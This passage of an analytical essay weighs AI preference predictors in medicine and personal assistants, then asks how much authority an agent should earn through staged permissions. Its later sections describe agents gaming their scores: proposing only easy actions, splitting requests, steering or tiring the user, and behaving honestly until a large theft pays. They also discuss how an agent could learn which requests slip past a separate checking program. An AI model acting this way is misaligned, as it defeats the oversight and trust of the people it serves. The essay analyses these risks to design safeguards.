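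The most ambitious proposal is the *personalized patient preference predictor*, or P4, a language model trained further on one patient's emails, medical records and other writing. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends the idea, but its proposers had not finished a detailed prototype when they published. They are encouraged by the first version of Park and colleagues' simulations of survey respondents, and write that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most human surrogates achieve.

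That comparison is misleading because the 85% is a score divided by retest agreement, whereas the surrogates' 68% is plain accuracy. In Park and colleagues' latest analysis, plain accuracy with the same older model was about 66%. A P4 might still do better than a family, since the questions were different from the medical ones, but this result gives little reason to expect a large advantage.

### The argument for following the better predictor

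The case for giving a predictor authority starts from the premise that respecting Ruth means doing what she would have chosen. If the assistant predicts her choices more accurately than her brother does, following him will more often mean giving her treatment she would have refused or withholding treatment she would have wanted. His comfort or legal status seems a poor reason to accept those mistakes. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposal to give an "autonomy algorithm" the authority to decide for patients who have no legally authorized surrogate, provided it performs well.

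How strong this argument is depends on how much better the predictor is. Here is an imaginary group of 100 patients, each facing a yes-or-no decision, with accuracy rates close to those in the studies:

| | Family right | Family wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor right | 54 | 17 | 71 |
| Predictor wrong | 14 | 15 | 29 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

If doctors always followed the predictor, three more patients would get what they would have chosen. Across a whole health system, that would be a lot of people. But the predictor and the family disagree about 31 patients, and the predictor is right about only 17 of them (55%), so doctors would also overrule 14 families who were right.

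The predictor is more useful as a second opinion. When it agrees with the family, both are right in 54 of 69 cases, or 78%, so doctors have good reason to be more confident. When it disagrees, doctors would have a reason to ask the family to explain their view. Earp and colleagues also make this point, and suggest that the conversation could reveal that a relative is being influenced by money or their own emotional needs.

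If a much more accurate predictor were right 95% of the time and families 68%, it would be right in at least 86% of their disagreements, and "her brother knows her" would be a weak objection. The remaining objections are about something other than accuracy.

### Statistics as the wrong kind of reason

Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in his condition, a predictor would infer that he probably would too. Critics of such predictors can accept that the prediction is probably right and still object to acting on it. They can argue that the doctors would be letting him die because of his ancestry and education, when the decision should reflect something he believed or cared about.

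Earp and colleagues reply that it can help to know whether a grandfather wants treatment even if nobody knows why. They also doubt that surrogates often understand a patient's reasons, given how poorly they predict the patient's choices. A brother who assumes Ruth wants what he wants isn't acting on her reasons either.

These replies are good arguments against the idea that families decide for the right reasons and machines for the wrong ones. They don't fully answer the objection, because a family can at least consider the patient's reasons. If the Native American man once told his daughter that he wanted every possible treatment, she can act on that, while a purely demographic predictor would not change its answer.

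The P4 is meant to solve this problem by using the patient's own words. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it can't. Suppose Ruth once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a ventilator. Her brother and the doctors could just read the message. Training a model on it would add nothing, and would lose the date, the recipient and any sign that she was joking. Now suppose she never wrote anything relevant. The model would still produce an answer that sounded like her, and her family might take it for her own view, but the content would come from patterns in other people's writing. In Marchegiani's example, a model might infer that a patient who orders Chinese food and watches horror films would refuse life support.

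As an alternative, Marchegiani proposes a *patient preference retriever*, which would search a patient's messages and records for relevant statements. It would quote each one with its date and source, and sort them by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would decide how much weight to give each statement.

The warning about invented answers in Ruth's voice is convincing, but the dilemma leaves out much useful evidence. Ruth may never have mentioned ventilators, but she may have turned down two risky operations, nursed her mother through a long illness and complained for years about losing her independence. None of these facts settles the question, but together they might reveal a lot about her. Balepur and colleagues' research assistants also predicted users better from their past choices than from the rules the users wrote for themselves. Marchegiani's requirement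 that evidence directly express the patient's values would exclude much of this, even though a thoughtful brother would surely consider it.

The loss of dates and context is also a problem with one way of building the predictor, which is to train it on Ruth's messages beforehand. A model that reads the messages when asked could cite them. Earp and colleagues describe a P4 that cites a dated email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. This is very close to what Marchegiani wants if the family can open the email and check it, but otherwise the model might have made it up.

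### What the predictor should aim at

Better data also wouldn't settle whether a predictor should aim for what the patient would have chosen. Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan, one of their critics, that a P4 should look for the treatment most consistent with a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen something else. In their example, a patient refused intravenous medicine only because of a morbid fear of needles, and they think doctors shouldn't withhold it for that reason once the patient is unconscious.

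This is the difference between predicted choice and informed endorsement, and most people would probably agree about the needles. But the available accuracy figures measure how often a predictor matches people's stated choices. A P4 that gave the intravenous medicine would be marked wrong if the patient had refused it in a questionnaire. Developers could therefore report excellent accuracy without having tested for informed endorsement, which was their aim. If they corrected for fears and weaknesses, someone would have to decide which of a patient's wishes were really fears.

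Earp and colleagues acknowledge that no method can be fully validated for these patients. The patient can't confirm the prediction, may die if it was wrong, and may have changed by the time they recover. Earp and colleagues propose comparing predictors with surrogates on hypothetical cases. This seems the best available test, but it measures what people say about an illness they are only imagining. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, 2026) suggest a different use for predictors, which is to help work out a patient's best interests.

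### Evidence and mandate

If a P4 overcame all these problems and was nearly always right about Ruth, it would provide excellent *evidence* of what she wanted. Whether it also had a *mandate*, the authority to act on that evidence, would be a separate question.

By signing an advance directive, Ruth makes a decision about her future treatment, much as she would transfer a house by signing a deed. A neighbor might predict with certainty that she is about to sell him the house, but he wouldn't own it until she did. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who thought it was a mistake to treat a directive only as unusually good evidence of what the patient would choose, because directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making* likewise argues that the legitimacy of surrogate decisions doesn't depend primarily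 on how accurately they predict a patient's preferences.

The same reasoning explains why hospitals don't choose surrogates by testing who best predicts the patient's wishes. If Ruth names her brother as her surrogate, he has the authority to decide for her, even though surrogates chosen by patients predict no better than other relatives. She may have chosen him for his accuracy, but she may also trust him to cope with facts she couldn't foresee, or want someone who loves her to make the decision. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) lists among the objections to predictors that patients have preferences about how others decide for them, as well as about the treatment.

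A defender of predictors can use the same argument, because some patients might prefer a predictor. In a survey of 1,169 people that Refolo and colleagues describe, 78.9% said they would want a predictor to be part of the process if they were incapacitated after a car accident, and 15.2% were opposed. Supporters' reasons included getting the treatment they wanted and sparing their families. Of 26 experienced surrogates in another study, 21 were in favor. But people who want a predictor to be part of the process may not want it to decide. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting people state in their directives whether they would rather rely on a surrogate or on a predictor. Anyone who chose the predictor would have authorized it to decide, whether or not it was more accurate than the surrogate.

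When the patient has said nothing, someone else has to decide how much weight a prediction gets. According to Funer and Hempeler, the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler envisioned three possible roles for a predictor:

| Role | What happens if the family disagrees with the prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Aid to discussion | The family and doctors consider it and decide |
| Weak default | The family can set it aside by objecting |
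| Strong default | Doctors follow it unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values |

The same predictor, with the same accuracy, could have any of these roles. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, now defend a modest one, in which using the P4 is optional and doctors and relatives remain responsible for the decision. This answers the objection that prediction isn't an exercise of autonomy, since the P4 would only inform people who already have the authority to decide.

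In practice it may be hard to keep the predictor in an advisory role. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* considers a family who believe that their mother's treatment no longer fits her values, while a P4 predicts that she would want it to continue. Because courts rank substituted judgment above best interests, the doctors might feel bound by the prediction even if everyone had agreed to treat it as advice. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, and that a family can decline to use the P4. Declining helps if the family do so beforehand, but they would find the prediction much harder to ignore once they had seen it.

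### When the person can still answer

Ruth is usually awake and able to tell her assistant what she wants, so the best argument for relying on predictions in medicine, that nobody can ask the patient, usually doesn't apply to her. Asking her may be annoying or slow, but her answer gives the assistant the authority to act.

She can also delegate decisions without requiring a set level of accuracy. She might let the assistant run her calendar even though it still makes mistakes, because she hates doing it herself, and leave her medical decisions to her brother even if the assistant predicts her choices better than he does. She can revoke either mandate at any time, and an unconscious patient's inability to do so is a good reason to demand more of whoever decides for them.

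An assistant usually comes closest to the hospital's problem when its user is temporarily out of reach. Ruth is on a ten-hour flight, and a client wants to know by evening whether she will take on a new project. If she has left an instruction that covers this, the assistant can follow it. If not, a prediction is the best evidence it has. But while the doctors have to either use the ventilator or not, the assistant can usually leave the decision to her, for example by telling the client that she is traveling and asking for another day. Acting on the prediction makes more sense when waiting would do serious harm, such as when someone is emptying her bank account and the assistant can freeze it.

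Earp and colleagues also describe a suggestion from Ballantyne and Style for turning predictions into mandates. While a person is still competent, a P4 could draft an advance directive for them to correct and approve. Ruth's assistant could likewise draft a list of the permissions it predicts she would grant and have her review it. A good predictor would leave her less to correct, but the list would have authority only because she approved it. She would also have to read it properly, since people in Anthropic's test who approved planted commands had given permission only in form.

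## How an agent can raise its score without deserving trust

Suppose Ruth approves a rule that gives her assistant more authority as it gets better at predicting her. The assistant could gain that authority without being on her side. Swindlers predict people well, because they need to know which story a victim will believe and how much money the victim will hand over.

Suppose two assistants both work out that Ruth would accept any phone contract up to $60 a month. One bargains with the phone company and brings her a contract for $40. The other earns a commission from the company and brings her one for $60. She accepts either offer, as each assistant predicted, so their scores are the same. Predicting her limit more accurately helps the second assistant find the most expensive contract she will accept.

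### Sharing someone's aims

Theories of delegation usually assume that, all else equal, people give more authority to agents who share their preferences. *Delegating to Enemies* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2012) calls this *ally principle* an axiom of institutional design. A prediction score measures how much an agent knows about the principal's choices, not whether it shares the principal's preferences.

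The ally principle has exceptions, because agents often differ in more than their preferences. Harvard Law School's *Gersen and Vermeule on Delegating to Enemies in Columbia Law Review* gives the example of justices choosing law clerks. Some hire only clerks who share their ideology, but others recognize that a hard-working opponent can be more useful than a slightly less hard-working ally. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) found that the principle can also fail when the difference between two agents' biases is small.

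Another exception arises when the agent is an organization. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) models a subordinate who sets a policy and a boss who can change it, but only with some effort. Suppose Congress wants the policy at 0, the subordinate wants it at 10, and the boss will accept any policy within 3 points of the boss's own ideal. If the boss also wants 0, the subordinate can set the policy at 3 and the boss will leave it there. If the boss wants −3, the subordinate has to come down to 0, which is what Congress wants. By the same logic, if Ruth's assistant tends to overspend and its approval gate lets small excesses through, a gate with stricter spending standards than Ruth's might suit her better than one that matches her preferences.

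Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, treat an agent's accuracy, its values and its *reach* (the options open to it) as separate quantities. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 points, or leave it shut and get nothing. She always opens it and gets 2 points on average. Bob knows more than she does, because he has learned one of the two values that aren't in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob is equally likely to value opening the box 4 points more than she does or 3 points less, so letting him decide lowers her average to 1.92, slightly less than she gets by deciding for herself.

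Bob would have been worth using if his bias had been smaller. People hire financial advisers on this basis, although they would rather not pay the fees. Herrmann and colleagues prove that Alice should let an agent make *every* decision only if its aims are almost perfectly aligned with hers, but that she can tolerate much more misalignment if it makes only a limited set of decisions. So Ruth's assistant doesn't need perfectly aligned aims to order her groceries, but she does need some idea of how far its aims are from hers, which she can't get from its prediction score.

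The score can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with how well the assistant understands her.

### Sticking to easy decisions

Suppose an assistant predicts Ruth correctly 95% of the time on easy decisions, such as reordering soap, and 60% of the time on hard ones, such as whether to accept a client's terms. Neither figure changes all year, but the assistant proposes more and more easy actions and leaves more of the hard decisions to her:

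| | Easy proposals | Hard proposals | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 40 | 60 | 38 + 36 | 74% |
| June | 80 | 20 | 76 + 12 | 88% |
| December | 100 | 0 | 95 + 0 | 95% |

If Ruth's rule grants full authority at 90%, the assistant qualifies in December without having improved at anything. Once it makes all her decisions, in the same proportions as in January, it will be right 74% of the time again.

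An agent's score can rise without it deserving more trust, even if nobody plans this. A developer who trains an assistant to get more of its proposals accepted will reward it for making safe ones. Ruth may deal with the difficult matters herself, leaving the assistant with easier decisions to predict. An assistant can also split one purchase into three requests, for the shop, the address and the payment, and collect three nearly certain approvals. Where users approve almost everything, as in Claude Code, even a poor predictor can get an excellent score by making enough routine requests.

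An assistant that asks only when it is sure of a "yes" never makes a suggestion that might surprise its principal. It wouldn't propose canceling the gym membership she has renewed for years, even if she would welcome the idea.

An assistant can reasonably stick to what it does well, but a 95% score for predicting which soap its principal will choose doesn't justify letting it handle client contracts.

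The remedy is to test the assistant on randomly chosen decisions. A separate program could log every decision that comes up, including those the assistant leaves to Ruth, and pick some at random. The assistant would record a prediction for each before Ruth answered. If the mix of decisions stayed the same all year, its score on these tests would be about 74% in both January and December.

Random tests work less well for rare decisions. If ten of a year's 1,000 decisions are serious, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. The program could test serious decisions more often, but someone would have to define "serious" beforehand, and even ten tests would be too few to reliably detect an error rate of one in a hundred. The log also omits any decision that nobody recognized as one. If the assistant files a letter from Ruth's bank as junk, the log won't include the decision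 about how to answer it.

### Making the person easier to predict

A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, but an assistant's prediction can affect what Ruth does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write that in such cases "there are now two ways to be good at prediction". One is learning what people do, and the other is steering them toward something easier to predict. In simplified form, they split a predictor's error into two parts:

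error after the predictor is in use = error on people as they were + change in error from influencing them

Suppose Ruth buys the same brand of coffee 70% of the time, and her assistant always predicts that brand, so its error rate is 30%. The assistant then starts putting that brand in her basket by default, and she buys it 90% of the time. Its error rate falls to 10% because it steered her, although it has learned nothing. Retraining it on her recent purchases wouldn't expose the problem, because those purchases now fit its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this situation to an echo chamber.

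An assistant could make Ruth more predictable by tiring her out. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people refused fewer of those commands as they tired over a long session, so a program that always predicted approval would have improved from 83% to 95% accuracy on them.

An agent could also raise its score by choosing questions that lead to the answers it already expects. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies a similar tactic in shopping, using simulated shoppers and an assistant that asks about whichever feature favors a sponsored product. If Ruth is looking for a kettle, the assistant might ask whether she would like one that boils quickly, but never ask about noise, which she cares about more. Her answer is truthful and the recommendation follows from it, but she still gets the wrong kettle.

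#### Changing what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an AI system's actions can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Because the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it does better by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to keep to her plan. She ends up happily eating fast food and approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified when she first asked for help.

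They calculate when such influence raises an AI system's score. Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes at first but comes to enjoy. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. The total is zero after two rounds and +100 after three, and it keeps growing with each further round.

Making a system optimize only the immediate result would remove this incentive, but it can create others. For example, clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the service less later, so such a system will use it even when one with a longer planning horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is safe in every case.

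Their systems maximize approval or satisfaction, while the proposal rewards correct predictions. The two incentives overlap when an assistant is scored on how often Ruth accepts its suggestions. If it is scored only on accuracy, its score rises as her choices become more regular, whether she becomes happier or more miserable.

#### Experiments with real choices

Recent experiments show that assistants can shift people's choices a great deal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favored. Each participant's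 detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first by a neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
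| By a chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A program that always predicted "this person will choose a sponsored book" would have been right 22% of the time for readers using the search page and 61% of the time for those using the persuasive chatbot, without any information about them. The order of the books made little difference, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot said about them.

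Participants could then swap their book for $1. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about five points in the three groups with persuasive chatbots, and most of those who had first kept it still did. So asking Ruth afterwards whether she is happy with a choice may not reveal that the assistant talked her into it. But these chatbots had instructions to persuade, and people may not have felt strongly about a choice as minor as a free book.

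An AI can influence people without being instructed to persuade them. In the lab studies in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers assigned people to talk about their feelings with either an AI or a human, then let them choose which to talk to next. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Using an assistant every day could change Ruth's habits in the same way.

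But influence can also be good for people. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then were randomly assigned either to talk to a chatbot or to go straight to their final choice. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers more accurate on tasks that had a correct one. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

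Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. A version instructed to be more supportive had no significant effect on how far apart people's choices were. An assistant that never influenced Ruth would be much less useful, since it couldn't even tell her that the trains aren't running.

#### Measuring before the influence

That experiment suggests a remedy. Ruth could say what she is inclined to do before she sees the assistant's suggestion, and on some randomly chosen decisions the assistant could make no suggestion at all. If it predicts her choices well only when she has seen its suggestion, much of its score probably comes from influencing her.

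A low score on this test could also mean that the assistant gave good advice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the average gap between the choices of people with opposite initial leanings was 1.03 standard deviations without the chatbot and about 0.81 with it. People's initial leanings predicted their final choices less well with the chatbot, partly because some of them had learned something. Someone would have to look at what the assistant said to tell whether it had persuaded people or informed them.

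For slower changes, a developer could record Ruth's preferences before she starts using the assistant and judge it by that record. Carroll and colleagues show that this can lead to *lock-in*, where a system holds someone to preferences they would otherwise have outgrown. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and keeps encouraging them. Updating the record periodically may not help, because a person the system has already influenced may ask for more of the same.

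A system that uses someone's original preferences may still change them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, and he then hates it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for such a system, including satisfying a person's initial, current or final preferences. Each aim either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. The most cautious aim allows the system to act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would be at least as well off as without the system. Under this rule, Ruth's assistant could still archive newsletters, but it might never help her quit smoking, because the Ruth who wants a cigarette would object.

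### Behaving well until it pays not to

An agent whose authority depends on its record has a reason to keep that record clean, whether or not it would misuse the authority. The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models the same problem in people. Someone must decide whether to trust another person, and can judge that person's motives only by their actions. The other person may be a friend, who wants the same things, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy who lies immediately gains very little and loses all credibility. So the enemy tells the truth while the stakes are low, and lies once they are high enough that the lie is worth the lost credibility.

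Suppose a dishonest assistant could steal $5 from Ruth's first grocery order, but she would then notice and get rid of it. If it behaves honestly for a few months, she might give it access to her savings, and it could steal $5,000. The assistant would gain more on average by waiting if its chance of getting that access is greater than one in 1,000.

This affects how much Ruth can learn from a good record. Say she starts out 90% sure that the assistant is honest, and it then handles ten small orders properly. If a crooked assistant would cheat on half of its orders, it would have only a one in 1,024 chance of handling all ten properly, so she can now be 99.99% sure. But if a crooked assistant would behave perfectly on small orders, its record would look the same as an honest one's, and she should still be only 90% sure, even after a hundred more small orders.

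*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies a patient player who announces a plan to each of a series of other players before acting. Some patient players always do what they announce, while opportunists do whatever suits them. The patient player can do well by building a reputation for honesty, at least when the others are unsure which actions are available. So an opportunist may have a long record of keeping promises.

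Reputation can also keep an agent honest. Sobel's theory explains how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts, since someone with enough to gain from being trusted in the future has a reason to behave well. A crooked assistant might run Ruth's errands honestly for years if nothing it could steal were worth more than the job. It becomes dangerous when one decision is worth more to it than everything it could expect to gain later.

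A good record on small tasks doesn't suggest that an AI agent has hidden motives, and the agent may have none. Even without a plan to swindle anyone, it could come to behave differently when its behavior affects its score, because language models respond to how people score them. Carroll and colleagues note, for example, that training on people's approval can encourage flattery.

One remedy is to have a separate program predict what Ruth wants and check the agent's actions against those predictions. The agent then can't gain authority by predicting her well, and the predictor has none to gain. This also makes it harder for the agent to misreport its confidence. Claude Code's approval gate uses a similar separation, although it doesn't try to predict the user's choices.

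But if the separate predictor scores 98%, that measures only how well the predictor knows Ruth, not what the agent aims to do. The predictor protects her by blocking actions, which works only for actions it sees and understands. The agent still chooses what to propose, so it can learn which requests get through. If the agent has influenced Ruth's tastes, the predictor will learn the influenced ones. If both programs run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes.

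Surprise tests could help catch an agent that behaves well only on small tasks, provided that it can't tell them from real work and that they include the kinds of decisions where it would gain by cheating. A realistic test of whether an agent would misuse Ruth's savings has to offer what looks like access to them. She could lose the money if the access is real and the agent fails, but the agent may notice if the access is fake. Herrmann and colleagues make the related point that learning when to delegate by trial and error works less well as the stakes rise. Greater authority also gives an agent options it didn't have while it was building its record. For example, an assistant that has only bought groceries has had no chance to show what it would do with a bank account.

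## Granting authority in stages

Ruth can use *staged permissioning*, which widens an agent's authority step by step as its record meets set criteria. In most versions, the agent first suggests actions, then acts after she approves, then acts and reports to her, and finally acts alone. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which describes agents that repair computer networks, adds a further step in which the agent can revise its own procedures.

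### A published ladder

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) sets unusually specific criteria for companies that deploy agents. Its four levels have the names of jobs:

| Level | What the agent may do | Time at the level below | Accuracy required | Who must approve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intern | Read data and report | – | – | – |
| Junior | Recommend actions, and take them once a person approves | 2 weeks | – | Technical and business owners |
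| Senior | Take approved kinds of action and notify people afterwards | 4 weeks | Over 95% | The same, plus the security team |
| Principal | Act alone within its domain and escalate unusual cases | 8 weeks | Over 99% | The same, plus the risk committee |

Every promotion also requires a record free of critical incidents, security tests that get tougher at each level, and evidence of a benefit to the business. Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent.

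The 95% test is weak because it measures how often people accept a Junior agent's recommendations. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so a typical agent there would at least come close to passing. An agent whose user had stopped reading the prompts would pass easily. The criteria also count weeks instead of decisions. A Junior agent that made 20 recommendations in its four weeks would pass this test if people accepted them all.

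Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose promoting an agent one skill at a time. To qualify, the agent must have had few of its recent outputs corrected, and a smaller share than three batches earlier. A person must then authorize the promotion. The software withdraws the authority without anyone's approval when corrections become too frequent or requests too unfamiliar. Taken literally, the promotion rule would never promote an agent that was perfect from the start, because its correction rate could not fall.

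### How much evidence a promotion needs

Suppose the assistant has made n decisions of one kind and Ruth has disagreed with none of them. If its true error rate is e, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n

Any higher error rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty.

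| Clean decisions | The error rate could still be | Time needed at ten decisions a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 1 day |
| 20 | 14% | 2 days |
| 200 | 1.5% | 20 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 8 years |

Taneja and Weber's *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses this calculation to criticize the common rule of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing whether agents damage networks, uses the same bound and needs a few hundred clean runs to show a damage rate below 1%.

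If Ruth promotes her assistant after 200 clean decisions and it then makes ten a day alone, it could make about 55 mistakes a year at an error rate consistent with its record. She could probably accept that for newsletters. If the record included one mistake, the bound would be about 4.7/n, and she would need about 315 decisions rather than 200 to reach 1.5%.

The bound assumes that the decisions are independent. If all 200 concerned newsletters from the same ten senders, they are closer to 10 independent decisions than to 200, and the bound is closer to 26%.

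It also assumes that Ruth notices mistakes. If she catches only a fraction r of them, the bound becomes 3/(r × n). Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. If Ruth caught mistakes at that rate, 200 approvals in a row would be compatible with an error rate as high as 11%.

### When a record expires

A record comes from one version of the assistant doing certain tasks for one person, and any of these can change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a record collected with one model, set of prompts and surrounding software describes only that combination. The large differences between models in the escalation experiments suggest that a new model may predict Ruth better on average and still be more willing to act when it is unsure. A new calendar app might handle time zones differently. Ruth might lose her job and start refusing purchases she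 used to approve readily.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) doesn't count expired evidence toward an agent's promotion. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, automatically demotes an agent when its results worsen past a threshold, as they might after a model upgrade.

Some records will expire before they are long enough to be useful. Suppose Ruth makes five decisions a week about sharing client documents. Showing that the assistant's error rate is below 1% takes about 300 decisions without an error, or 60 weeks. If the developer replaces the model every six months and the count restarts each time, the assistant will never reach 300.

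A developer can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new model on Ruth's logged decisions before letting it act. This takes minutes and would reveal whether the new model predicts her much worse than the old one did. It can't show how the new model behaves when its own actions lead to situations that aren't in the log, and it won't help if Ruth has changed rather than the model.

### What stages do well

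A short record is weak evidence that an agent rarely makes serious mistakes, but it will usually reveal an agent that makes frequent ones. Suppose a badly configured assistant gets one order in five wrong. It has a 99% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 orders. With a limit of $5 per order, the four mistakes Ruth should expect would cost her at most $20, compared with $2,000 if the limit were $500. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes its own ladder for the same reason, to limit the harm from early mistakes.

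The assistant also learns from Ruth's corrections while little is at stake, and she learns what it tends to get wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, among the company's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits with users and agent learning about each other, though better models presumably explain part of the improvement.

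The economist Joel Watson studied a similar strategy, which he called "starting small", in models of partnership. Each partner worries that the other might betray them for a quick gain. Two partners who want to cooperate can build a lasting relationship, even if both are very suspicious, by starting with low enough stakes and raising them gradually. For this to work, a betrayal has to be visible, so that the victim can end the partnership, and the stakes have to rise slowly enough that an opportunist has no reason to wait for a bigger prize.

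The limit may have to rise very slowly. Suppose a dishonest assistant has a 10% chance each month of losing its position for some unrelated reason. If its spending limit rises by less than 11% a month, it does better by stealing immediately, when there is little to take. But at that pace, the limit takes about five and a half years to grow from $5 to $5,000. Raising the limit in a few large steps would let an honest but unreliable assistant's mistakes show while losses are small, but it would give a dishonest assistant a reason to behave until the next increase.

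### From small decisions to large ones

An agent that gains authority in stages builds most of its record on low-stakes decisions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a separate record for each class of action, because hundreds of successful restarts of a computer service aren't evidence that an agent can safely replace the passwords that other systems depend on. The book also concludes that an agent can't earn more authority over an action whose serious failures are too rare to measure with the available data, even if its record is perfect.

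How to divide actions into classes is a matter of judgment. An assistant that orders soap well can probably order shampoo, and requiring separate records for each would waste Ruth's time. If 1,000 decisions a year fall evenly into 50 classes, each class gets only 20, too few to rule out an error rate of 14%. With only two or three broad classes, the assistant would qualify sooner, but soap orders might count as evidence about client contracts.

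Some schemes exclude certain actions from staged authority. Taneja and Weber divide an agent's actions into 33 classes and always require approval for 13 of them, however good the agent's record. This limit is sensible, but it means that someone has to decide on other grounds whether an agent should take the most serious actions alone.

### Easier to widen than to narrow

Ruth can widen her assistant's authority with one click on "don't ask again", and the questions stop immediately. To narrow it, she has to remember what she allowed, find the setting and accept more interruptions. She also gets fewer reminders that the permission exists, because the assistant no longer asks. So there is good reason to expect permissions to accumulate, although direct measurements of how often people withdraw them seem to be lacking.

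*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI, addresses this by making promotion slow and demotion fast. It recommends waiting at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, but any team member can demote the AI immediately, without anyone's approval. Ruth could also have permissions lapse after three months unless she renews them. If she has granted dozens, though, she may renew them all without reading the list.

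Demotion can also be too fast. An assistant that makes 100 decisions a month with a 1% error rate has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake each month. If any mistake demotes it, it will keep losing and regaining authority while its reliability stays the same. Weber and Taneja avoid this by demoting an agent when its rate of corrections is too high. A rate is suitable for minor mistakes like misfiling newsletters, but emailing Ruth's tax records to a stranger even once should be enough to suspend the assistant's permission to send files.

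### Watching less as the record improves

A good record can make Ruth less careful, which makes later evidence less reliable. Here is an invented example:

| | First month | Sixth month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals that are wrong | 5% | 2% |
| Share of wrong proposals that Ruth catches | 80% | 20% |
| Proposals she corrects | 4% | 0.4% |
| Wrong proposals that go ahead | 1% | 1.6% |

The assistant has improved and its correction rate has fallen by 90%, so under most staged schemes it would gain authority. But more of its mistakes now go uncaught than before.

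Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness in their scheme. They cite research on *automation complacency*, people's tendency to check a machine less carefully once it seems dependable, and recommend planting occasional errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. If Ruth misses most of the planted errors, her recent approvals shouldn't count toward a promotion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests asking reviewers, before they see the answer, what an action will affect and how they would undo it. Either test would use up some of the time the ladder is supposed to save Ruth, so she would probably want them only before large promotions.

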